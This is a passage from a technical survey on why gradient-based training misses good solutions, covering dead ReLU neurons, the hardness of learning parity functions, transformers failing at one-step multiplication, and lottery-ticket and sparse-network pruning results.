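Most real tasks have no planted network, and a network of limited size may be unable to fit the target function exactly. Jentzen and Riekert proved that when it cannot, the probability that training misses the exact minimum tends to one as the network grows. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared expected loss, trained by SGD with or without momentum, AdaGrad, RMSprop or Adam. The inputs must have a continuous density on a bounded box, and the target function must be continuous. Common ways of choosing the starting weights satisfy the theorem's conditions.

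Dead neurons are the cause. Each one could have lowered the loss a little further, so any weights with a loss close enough to the minimum must use every neuron. None of these optimizers can revive a neuron that is dead on the whole input box.

A wide network almost certainly starts with at least one dead neuron. If the network has a single input that ranges between −1 and 1, a neuron with weight w and bias b is dead when b is negative and larger in magnitude than w. This has a probability of one quarter if both numbers come from the same symmetric distribution. The chance that none of m neurons is dead is 0.75ᵐ, which is about 6 percent for ten neurons and 0.3 percent for twenty. Rescaling all the starting weights does not prevent this, since it leaves the signs unchanged.

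The theorem does not apply to a student that can copy its teacher, because an exact fit exists. But a student no wider than its teacher has the same weakness, since losing even one neuron normally prevents an exact fit. A wider student may still be able to fit exactly when some of its neurons are dead.

Do and colleagues later extended the result to deep ReLU networks. Both theorems leave open how far from the minimum training ends.

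Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, proved that in a simplified case gradient flow ends with a loss very close to the global minimum. Their networks have one input and one hidden layer, the target is an increasing function, and training changes only the biases, starting from specially chosen random values. The loss landscape still contains many spurious minima, but with high probability the loss after long training is at most a constant times m^(−κ), where m is the width and κ is some positive number. The final loss therefore tends to zero as the network gets wider, although a run may never reach the exact minimum.

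In simulations, they also trained all parameters of networks with up to three hidden layers, using SGD, and Adam for those with two. The runs appeared to avoid the bad local minima. They also appeared to miss the global minimum, but ended with a loss very close to it.

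## Learning parity functions

When the labels come from a parity function, gradient descent can fail to reduce the initial error at all, even though a small network could fit the labels exactly. By contrast, when a student network fails to match its teacher, gradient descent may still remove most of the initial error.

Each subset S of the input bits defines a parity function, which equals 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are ones and 0 otherwise. For example, if S consists of bits 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has the label 1 because all three of these bits are ones. Flipping any one bit in S flips the label, and the bits outside S have no effect.

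A few ReLUs are enough to compute a parity. Let s be the number of ones among three chosen bits. The expression

max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the parity. Each further bit needs one more ReLU to extend the zigzag. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a similar construction for any subset, with |S| + 1 ReLUs and weights of moderate size.

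Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested whether training finds such weights. For various input lengths d, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs to compute the parity of a random subset of the bits, using uniformly random inputs. The task got harder as d grew. At around 30 bits, the network had about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, but its accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable training time. They attribute the failure to a lack of information in the gradient, not to spurious minima or saddle points.

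### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one, the parity p_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. For two different subsets S and T, the product p_S(x) · p_T(x) contains only the bits in exactly one of them, because every shared bit appears twice and its square is 1. This product averages to zero over uniformly random inputs. Any two different parities therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs, so knowing that the target is not T doesn't help in getting closer to S.

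Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output f(x) with respect to its weights. The gradient of the expected squared loss ½(f(x) − p_S(x))² is

E[f(x) g(x)] − E[p_S(x) g(x)],

where E denotes the average over inputs. Only the second term depends on the target. For a single weight j, the averages E[p_S(x) gⱼ(x)] for all possible S are the coordinates of the function gⱼ along 2ᵈ perpendicular axes, one for each parity. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these coordinates add up to E[gⱼ(x)²], so their average over the 2ᵈ targets is E[gⱼ(x)²]/2ᵈ. Adding up all the weights shows that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most

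G²/2ᵈ, where G² = E‖g(x)‖².

For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most G/32,768. This is hard to measure from random examples, although a computer can represent a number that small. Averaging over B examples estimates the gradient with an error of up to about G/√B, so the target-dependent part may be detectable only when B reaches about a billion, roughly the number of possible inputs. With 10 bits, about 1,000 examples would be enough.

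The bound holds for any differentiable model at any setting of its weights. A wider or deeper network may have a larger G, but the sampling error also grows with G. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for common classification losses. Shamir had earlier proved a similar result for real-valued inputs, with labels that are a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Averages and individual examples

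The task is easy for an algorithm that handles examples one at a time. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each example gives a linear equation in the sᵢ modulo 2. If the input 100 has label 1, then s₁ = 1. If 110 also has label 1, then s₁ + s₂ is odd, so s₂ = 0. If 011 has label 1 too, then s₃ = 1, and S consists of bits 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves such equations for any number of bits. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine S with probability about 99.9 percent.

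This depends on clean labels. If some labels are wrong, some of the equations are false and elimination fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats noisy parity as a separate problem and cites an algorithm for it that runs faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time.

Gradient descent on the expected loss uses only averages over the inputs, and averaging can hide the exact information in each example. Kearns proved in 1998 that statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages, cannot learn parities efficiently because they need either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) points out that gradient descent with full, slightly noisy gradients belongs to this class, whereas SGD on one example at a time does not.

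Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, constructed a starting network from which SGD on single examples can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The same starting network works for every target parity. By contrast, with full gradients and a little noise, no starting network of polynomial size makes this possible in a polynomial number of steps. Abbe and Sandon therefore stress that the small variance of the gradient does not prove that SGD must fail. However, their starting network in effect encodes a computer program in its weights. They believe that SGD from ordinary random weights cannot learn parities in polynomial time, but they did not prove it.

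### Fitting the examples without learning the rule

Gradient descent can reach almost zero loss on a fixed training set with parity labels without learning the parity function. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated images of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and labeled each image by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLUs on 1,000 such images for up to 80 passes. The network fit the training set but did no better than guessing on 1,000 other images.

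The network had about 55,000 parameters for 1,000 yes-or-no labels, so it could fit them much as other networks fit random labels. The 1,000 images were more than enough to find the rule, since Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 169. The network could also have represented the rule. Its first layer could map the count of black squares from the range 0–169 to the range 0–13 without changing whether it is odd, and its second layer could compute the parity of the result. Some near-perfect solutions to the training problem therefore followed the rule and others did not, and SGD found one that did not.

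In their 2020 paper, Abbe and Sandon say they would not expect different behavior if fresh images were drawn at every step instead. That is plausible for test accuracy, but the loss that training minimizes would behave very differently. There are about 7 × 10⁵⁰ possible images, so practically none would appear twice, and SGD would be minimizing the expected loss. As long as the network predicted at chance, its average cross-entropy could not fall below about 0.69, the loss of a network that gives each label probability one half.

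With parity labels, gradient descent comes close to the global minimum of the training loss on 1,000 fixed images, but it makes no visible progress on the expected loss. The expected loss also has a minimum of essentially zero for a network that can represent the parity. Overparameterization helps with the training loss because it gives the network room to store each label separately, but this doesn't help with examples the network has never seen.

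### A single, known parity

The bound on the gradient's variance is an average over possible targets, so it does not show whether any particular parity is hard to learn. Ordinary random starting weights do not favor any input bit over another, so by symmetry all parities on the same number of bits are equally hard. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 of 30 bits, and the averaging argument applies to these parities as a group, and so to each of them. But there is only one way to choose all 30 bits, so the argument gives no bound for the full parity, even though it is no easier to learn in practice.

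Shoshani and Shamir proved that training fails for each fixed parity over sufficiently many bits, including the full parity. They analyzed networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and normally distributed starting weights. Gradient descent uses exact gradients of the expected loss plus a small random perturbation at each step. Their loss is −E[f(x) p_S(x)], which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for an exact fit. After T steps, the loss is still within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, except with a probability of at most

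(η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · e^(−|S|/18),

where η is the learning rate and σ is the size of the perturbations. The subset must also be large compared with the logarithm of the network's size and of the number of steps.

In the proof, the gradient for a hidden unit's weights depends on how strongly the unit's on/off state correlates with the parity. If the weights are all equal, this correlation can be as large as about 1/√|S|. For weights that point in a random direction, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4). The gradient is therefore tiny almost everywhere, so the perturbations dominate and the weights follow a nearly random walk. This walk is extremely unlikely to reach one of the rare regions with a useful gradient.

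The theorem does not directly explain the 30-bit experiment. Unless S has at least 125 bits, its probability bound for a 1,000-step run is above 1 and so gives no information. The theorem also does not cover SGD, or squared loss in networks with more than one hidden unit. For a single ReLU with squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir show that suitable weights would lower the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8|S|²) when |S| is even, but that the loss stays exponentially close to 1 during training. They conjecture that the difficulty extends to a very broad class of networks.

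The full parity is easy to learn from some starting weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) study hidden weights that are randomly +1 or −1. Every term wᵢxᵢ in a hidden unit's weighted sum is then also +1 or −1, so the sum determines how many terms are negative and hence their product. This product equals the full parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Each unit's weighted sum therefore determines the label, and the output layer only has to combine the units correctly. They prove that with d input bits, a width of order d⁴ is enough to learn the full parity perfectly in one full gradient step on the output weights.

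With normally distributed weights, the weighted sum has no such relation to the parity. Abbe and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent starting from these weights does no better than chance on any parity over at least half of the bits, after any polynomial number of steps. Training from ±1 weights still succeeds if each weight is randomly changed by an amount of order 1/d, but their analysis indicates that changes of constant size remove the advantage. They describe the success of ±1 weights as a special case.

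### Parities that gradient descent can learn

The variance argument depends on the number of candidate targets, which is far smaller if the subset is known to be small. Only 4,060 of the roughly one billion subsets of 30 bits have exactly three members. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained a variety of networks on fresh batches labeled by such sparse parities. The networks learned parities over k of n bits in a number of steps that grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, close to the lower limit for statistical query algorithms. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

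Barak and colleagues show that SGD makes steady progress during the plateau that does not show up in the loss, rather than searching at random until it finds the right bits. Suppose the label is the product of bits 1 and 2, and a hidden unit has equal weights on 31 bits. Multiplying the label by bit 1 leaves bit 2, so the gradient for the weight on bit 1 is proportional to the correlation between the unit's on/off state and bit 2 alone. The gradient for the weight on bit 3 is proportional to the correlation between that state and the product of bits 1, 2 and 3. The first correlation is 29 times as large as the second, so the weights on bits 1 and 2 grow faster than the others.

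Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) notes that they also prove that networks can learn sparse parities in polynomial time with a width that does not depend on the total number of input bits. On fixed training sets, they observed grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later starts to predict new ones correctly. A network that has memorized its examples can therefore still learn the rule, at least if the parity is sparse.

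The number of examples needed rises steeply with k. According to Abbe and colleagues, the best known bound for SGD on a two-layer network is about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 30 input bits, the bound is about 900 examples for a parity over three bits and 2 × 10¹³ for a parity over ten.

Structure in the inputs can also help. Different parities are uncorrelated only if the bits are uniform and independent. If each bit is independently +1 with probability 75 percent, a parity over three bits has a covariance of 0.19 with each bit it depends on and zero with every other bit, so even fitting a linear model can reveal which bits matter. This covariance shrinks as the parity includes more bits, and for 15 bits it is only about 0.00005. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023) prove in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* that two-layer networks can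 learn parities under a wider range of input distributions than earlier theorems covered. Their guarantee applies when the early gradients of randomly initialized units point often enough in directions that can be used to build a good classifier.

Abbe and Sandon think that labels for photographs are rarely as uncorrelated as parities. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to have some correlation with the color of that pixel, and gradient descent can start learning from that correlation.

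Labels for intermediate steps can also make a hard parity easy to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with groups of k images, each showing a line that sloped either up or down. The label of a group was the parity of its k slopes. A convolutional network gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores. Trained only on the final label, the system learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each line as a label, the system learned the task for larger groups too, within 2,500 steps.

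Learning both tasks from the final label alone was difficult, although recognizing a slope and computing the parity of three bits are each easy. Until the first network recognizes slopes, the second receives useless scores, and until the second computes the parity, the final label provides hardly any information about what the first should detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved for an idealized version that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with k. In the real networks, they measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients at the start of training and found it extremely small for three or more images. An earlier study had found a similar failure and attributed it to local minima.

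### A landscape with no bad minima that is still nearly flat

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that ruling out spurious local minima, as many theorems about training try to do, can leave the main difficulty unresolved. They study tree tensor networks, in which the inputs enter at the leaves of a tree and each node combines the outputs of its branches. A node's output is linear in each branch separately, so a node can multiply its branches' outputs. Such a network can represent any parity exactly, with one node for each step of the calculation. Kearns's theorem therefore applies, and gradient descent cannot learn an unknown parity with this network in a polynomial number of steps.

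Yet Furman and colleagues prove that, for every target the network can represent, a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest total size among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient flow that starts from weights with this property preserves it throughout training. From any other weights that are not a global minimum, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The main theorem, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, requires the expected squared loss and a tree without loops. They give examples in which spurious minima appear when such conditions do not hold.

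Training can be impractically slow even when every local minimum is global. One example is a network with output w₁w₂⋯wₘ, target 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂⋯wₘ − 1)², which has only global minima for any m. If every weight starts at 0.1 and follows gradient flow, the network converges to a global minimum both with m = 2 and with m = 17. With m = 2, the weights reach 0.9 after about 3 units of time. With m = 17, they need about 7 × 10¹³ units, because the gradient for each weight is scaled by the product of the other 16 and so starts at a size of about 10⁻¹⁶.

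Furman and colleagues find the same kind of flatness for the full parity of n bits. If every weight in the tree is ½, the network gives both answers the same score whatever the input. This point is a saddle, and within a small distance r of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). The surroundings therefore get flatter as inputs are added. For 32 bits the exponent is 17, compared with 2 at the saddle of the two-weight network. Theorems that guarantee a fast escape from saddle points generally require a direction in which the loss curves downwards. This saddle has no such direction, unlike those in the networks with squared units.

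They suggest that such saddles make parities hard for these networks, but they don't prove that training from a typical start comes near this one. The variance argument applies at every setting of the weights and doesn't depend on a saddle, so it remains the more general explanation. The new result rules out bad local minima as the cause of the failure, at least for this type of network. Gradient descent can take exponentially long to reach the lowest point of a loss even when the loss has no bad local minima.

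## Transformers trained to multiply in one step

Transformers can also get stuck far above the lowest loss they can attain. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Ordinary training failed even on the training problems, but another training method found weights for the same network that solve the task perfectly.

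### The task and the two training methods

One of their examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. In long multiplication, each digit of the product comes from a column of smaller products. The units digit depends only on 1·5. The fourth digit from the right depends on four products, 8·5 + 3·1 + 3·0 + 1·5 = 48, plus a carry of 1 from the column before. The column total is 49, so the digit is 9 and the next column receives a carry of 4. A middle digit therefore depends on most of the input digits, but earlier columns affect later ones only through the column total.

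The networks output the product one digit at a time. All numbers appear in reverse, with the units digit first, so each carry comes from columns the network has already processed. The main network had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights. The training set was a fixed list of 80,800 problems, about 0.1 percent of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

In ordinary training, each example consisted of the two numbers and their product. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes the other method, a curriculum that gradually removes the chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. At first, every training example includes the long multiplication, written out in 46 symbols. With each pass through the data, eight more symbols disappear from the start of the working, until only the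 numbers and the product remain.

### Where ordinary training stops

The network trained with the curriculum got every test problem right after 13 passes. The network trained the ordinary way got about 81 percent of individual digits right but only about 1 percent of whole products, on both training and new problems, and was no better after 60 passes. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did equally badly.

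Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and the gradient for each digit of the product. The losses on the two lowest digits and the highest one dropped to near zero almost at once, and so did their gradients. The highest digit is probably easy because it mostly depends on the leading digits of the two numbers. The network learned the third-lowest digit later but never learned the remaining four. All the remaining gradient then came from these middle digits, but their losses stayed flat. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

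Every pass used the same problems, so the loss that stalled was the training loss, and the expected loss stalled with it. In the parity experiment with 13 × 13 grids, the network memorized its 1,000 training images without learning the rule. The transformers here did neither, although the larger one, with 12 layers, probably had enough parameters to memorize the answers. The four middle digits of all 80,800 products contain at most about 1.1 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, about 300,000 parameters could store them, and a 12-layer transformer normally has many more. Longer training or a higher learning rate might therefore have lowered the training loss through memorization alone.

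Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, but a plateau doesn't establish this. They did not check the gradient and curvature of the whole loss, as Safran and Shamir did for their planted networks. The remaining gradient could be noise from small batches around a true local minimum, or the network could be slowly crossing a very flat region. Networks that learn sparse parities spend a long time on a plateau before the loss suddenly drops. The experiment shows that ordinary training stayed far from the global minimum for as long as anyone ran it.

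### A better solution in the same network

In its last passes, the curriculum uses the same examples and loss as ordinary training. Its final weights reach a far lower loss than ordinary training does with the same network, so the network's size is not the cause of the failure. A planted teacher rules out size in much the same way.

Bai and colleagues worked out part of how the successful network multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head mostly attends to one digit from each of the two numbers. It outputs a mixture of the vectors for these two digits, which is enough to determine their product, and the network stores this mixture at the current position. When the network later computes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs.

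To compute the third-lowest digit of the product, for example, the network must combine three pairs of digits. It stores one pair at the position of the second number's units digit and the other two at the position of that number's hundreds digit. It finds the pairs that determine the carry at the position of the first output digit.

The ordinarily trained network lacks this structure. When Bai and colleagues changed single input digits, its middle output digits did not respond to the lower input digits as they should, whereas the successful network's did. They could also predict the column totals from the successful network's internal state with a linear formula, but the same method gave much larger errors on the other network.

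### How the path changes the outcome

They then used the column totals to help ordinary training, without any written steps. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to output the column total for each digit. The network minimized

L = L_answer + λ · L_totals,

where L_answer is the ordinary loss, L_totals is the mean squared error of the predictors and λ sets its weight. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99 percent accuracy. It again learned the outer digits first, but then it worked inwards and learned the middle ones too.

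The predictors play no part in producing the answer, so one can discard them after training. This leaves the original network with a low ordinary loss, which gradient descent reached because the extra term changed the direction of its steps. The extra term probably helped because a column total lowers the ordinary loss only once later parts of the network can turn it into a digit, and those parts have nothing useful to learn from until the total exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same kind of deadlock with parities of sloping lines, and labels for the intermediate step resolved it there too. Adding such labels requires knowing the intermediate quantities in advance, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication.

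Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the path matters, because all their curriculum runs end with the same loss function. They started from GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model with 117 million parameters. On seven-digit numbers, the curriculum failed if they removed 16 symbols of the written steps per pass instead of eight, removed them from the end instead of the start, or did not reset the optimizer's running averages after each removal. On nine-digit numbers, only one of two runs that differed only in the random seed solved the task after all the written steps were removed, so even a good curriculum does not guarantee success.

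*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer trained with a similar curriculum can learn parities from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

### Easier problems and spaces between digits

Ordinary training does not always fail this badly. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that GPT-2 Small accurately multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits after training on 300,000 examples. The examples padded shorter numbers with leading zeros and listed the product's digits in reverse order. MathGLM, a transformer with 2 billion parameters, multiplied four-digit numbers with 95 percent accuracy. According to Deng and colleagues, both models were also trained on problems with fewer digits, while their own experiments used only full-length numbers. The shorter problems may have served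 as a curriculum.

The way numbers are written can affect how well a transformer learns to multiply, even when the training data are the same. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters to multiply numbers from 0 to 9999 without writing intermediate steps. Putting a space between neighboring digits raised its accuracy from 1 percent to as much as 89 percent. The table compares the results for numbers of up to four digits.

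| Study | Network | Training | Correct products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 layers, random start | Ordinary | About 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers, random start | With auxiliary loss | 99% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers, random start | Curriculum | 100% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, pretrained | Ordinary, 808,000 problems | 29% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, pretrained | Curriculum | 100% |
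| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, random start | Ordinary, 1 million problems | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, random start | Ordinary, with spaces | 78–89% |

With spaces, the network again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. Without them, it had still not learned the middle digits after 200,000 steps. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space lets the network prepare the next digit at a position that doesn't also have to represent the previous one. To support this, they replaced the internal state at one space with the state from a problem with a different carry, and the output for one of the middle digits changed to match the new carry in up to 84 percent of cases. They have not tested whether the spaces help for this reason or because they give the network more positions to compute with. They also ran the format without spaces only once, compared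 with three runs with spaces.

### The reply about layout

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because of how the digits are laid out. If a network with a fixed number of layers receives the digits in a row, a middle digit of the product depends on distant inputs. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only neighboring digits and a carry.

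Wei arranged the products of two binary numbers' bits in a grid. Cell (i, j) holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next row. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the totals without carrying would be 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the lowest bit. Carrying turns them into 100011, which is 35.

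A neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters learned this rule. It repeatedly applies the same small calculation to every cell of a grid and its neighbors. Wei trained it for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six bits, using the correct next state of the grid as the target for each step. It then correctly multiplied every pair tested, including numbers of 4,096 bits.

Larger models learned even this simple rule more reliably. Wei trained models of several sizes from ten random starts each, and counted a run as successful if the learned rule also worked on longer numbers. Three runs succeeded with 81 parameters, nine with 161 and all ten with 321. The smallest model can evidently represent the rule, so the extra parameters made training more likely to find it, just as extra neurons helped student networks learn a planted network.

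The result shows that gradient descent can learn multiplication easily in a suitable set-up. The finding that ordinary training missed a better solution still stands, because training with the curriculum reached one with the digits still in a row. The automaton's task was also much easier. Its input already contained every partial product, so it did not have to learn which digits to combine, and it was given the right answer for every intermediate step. Wei also trained transformers on the same grids. They predicted single steps perfectly and failed only when applying the rule repeatedly, so their difficulty was not in minimizing the training loss.

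### Models that write out the steps

These failures occur when models answer without written steps, but current models can multiply long numbers when they reason first. In 2024 tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 got 77 percent of four-digit products right with written steps and 4 percent without them. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested newer models on 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right with reasoning switched on.

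Mohsenvand also trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to do one step of a calculation at a time, such as multiplying two digits and adding a carry. A conventional program lays out the problem and passes the results from step to step. The steps have only 2,446 possible inputs across all the operations, and the trained model gets all of them right, so the combined system can multiply numbers of any length exactly.

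## Lottery tickets and the training of small networks

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights permanently to zero. Engineers can often prune more than 90 percent of a trained network's weights, usually the ones closest to zero, and lose little accuracy after some further training, so far fewer weights are enough for the task. But training the same remaining connections from new random weights usually gives a less accurate network. Good weights exist for the small network, but the easiest way to find them seems to be to train a large network and then prune it.

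### Finding a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a small network can train well on its own if it has the right starting weights. They searched for such networks with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give a large network random weights and store a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, for instance the 20 percent with the smallest magnitudes.
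4. Reset the surviving weights to their stored starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired.

If each round of pruning keeps 80 percent of the weights, about 51 percent remain after three rounds, 21 percent after seven and 3.5 percent after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin call the remaining subnetwork a winning ticket if, trained alone, it matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The search saves no computing time, since it can require fifteen or more complete training runs.

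The main example was LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights that classifies MNIST digits. A ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38 percent sooner than the full network. A ticket with only 3.6 percent of the weights (fewer than 10,000) still matched the full network's test accuracy. When the same connections received new random weights, accuracy started to drop below the full network's once only 21 percent of the weights remained. At that size, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the network with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. Three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, and their tickets were more accurate than the full networks even with little more than 2 percent of the weights.

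These differences are mostly in speed and test accuracy. By the end of training, nearly all the small networks classified every training example correctly, including LeNets with new random weights and only 5 percent of their connections. Under heavier pruning, the networks with new weights started to misclassify training examples sooner than the tickets did. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that small networks get stuck far above the lowest training loss.

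Frankle and Carbin also investigated why a ticket's starting weights matter. These weights moved further during training than the weights that pruning removed, so the explanation is not that they started near their final values. New weights drawn from the same distribution did little better than ordinary random ones, so the overall distribution does not explain it either. Small random changes to the starting weights hardly mattered, however, so a ticket depends on the approximate value each connection starts with, but not on the exact numbers.

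The lottery ticket hypothesis is that every large, randomly initialized network contains a winning ticket. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They said they had not tested this conjecture.

### Larger networks need a head start

The procedure failed on larger networks with standard settings. When Frankle and Carbin pruned VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights, and trained it at the usual learning rate, the original starting weights were no better than new ones. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training restored the advantage, and they found tickets with as little as 1.5 percent of the weights.

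In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found a more general remedy called rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in the full network's training instead of to their random starting values.

Frankle et al. (2020) trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with the examples in different random orders and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They call a network stable if the error on this line never rises more than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends. Most of the networks they tested are unstable at random initialization, and the error along the line rises to the level of guessing. If the copies share enough training before they are separated, they end in the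 same low-error region whatever the order of the examples.

The table shows how much accuracy heavily pruned networks lost when training restarted from their original random weights, and what fraction of training had passed when the full and pruned networks became stable.

| Network | Data | Accuracy lost | Full network stable after | Pruned network stable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.1 points | 0% | 0% |
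| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 16% | 3.5% |

Frankle and colleagues found that pruned networks regained the full network's accuracy when rewound to about the point in training at which they became stable. This is a correlation, but it also held when they changed the learning rate. The learning rate settings that let pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 reach full accuracy from their random starting weights also made these networks stable from the start.

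Rewinding also affected the training error. Pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 could reach zero training error if they started from weights taken from early in training, but did worse from the original random weights. The connections and the data were the same, so in this case the starting weights determined whether SGD fit the training set. The useful starting weights also no longer depended on luck alone, because they came partly from training the full network.

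### When a fresh start is enough

Some pruned networks train well from new random weights. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) examined structured pruning, which removes whole units or filters and so leaves an ordinary, smaller network. For all the leading structured methods it tested, training the small network from random weights worked at least as well as fine-tuning the weights that survived pruning. The paper concluded that the main benefit of pruning is the architecture it produces.

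*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes this result and attributes it to a badly chosen learning rate during fine-tuning. With a better learning-rate schedule, a ResNet-34 with some filters removed was more accurate after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. The dispute is over whether inherited weights give a further advantage, but the small networks in both studies trained reasonably well without them.

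Much of the disagreement about pruning individual weights comes down to how many weights remain, because the starting weights matter once little spare capacity is left. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80 percent of its weights and still match its original accuracy when trained from a new random start, but with heavier pruning the original starting weights worked much better. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 keeps its accuracy with randomly chosen connections as long as more than 16.8 percent of them remain, while ResNet-20 needs more than 80 percent. These thresholds are about 2.5 million weights for VGG-16 and 220,000 for ResNet-20, so a network that has lost most of its weights may still be large.

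### Why sparse networks are hard to train

A sparse network lacks most of the possible connections. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) studied sparse versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They gradually pruned a full network during training to get a good sparse solution. They then trained a network with the same connections from the start, once from the original random weights and once from new ones. Both runs ended with about the same accuracy, well below that of the pruned network. Because the pruned solution used the same connections, it was available to both runs, so SGD had missed better weights. This failure shows clearly in the training loss.

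They first checked for a barrier in the training loss between the starting weights and the good solution. The loss fell all the way along the straight line between the two, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found for ordinary networks, even from new random starting weights that had played no part in finding the solution. But gradient descent follows the steepest local slope, and the line to a distant solution may not be steep at the start. From the full network's starting weights, the loss along the line stayed almost flat for a long way before it dropped sharply.

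They then looked for a way from the poor solution to the good one. The straight line between them crosses a barrier as high as the loss of an untrained network. A curved path might avoid the barrier, so they considered curves of the form

B(t) = (1 − t)² θ_good + 2t(1 − t) θ_mid + t² θ_poor, with t between 0 and 1,

and trained the middle point θ_mid to make the average loss along the curve as low as possible. When θ_mid could use only the connections of the sparse network, they found no path on which the loss kept falling from the poor solution to the good one, even with a more flexible type of curve. When θ_mid could also use the missing connections, they consistently found paths on which the loss fell almost all the way.

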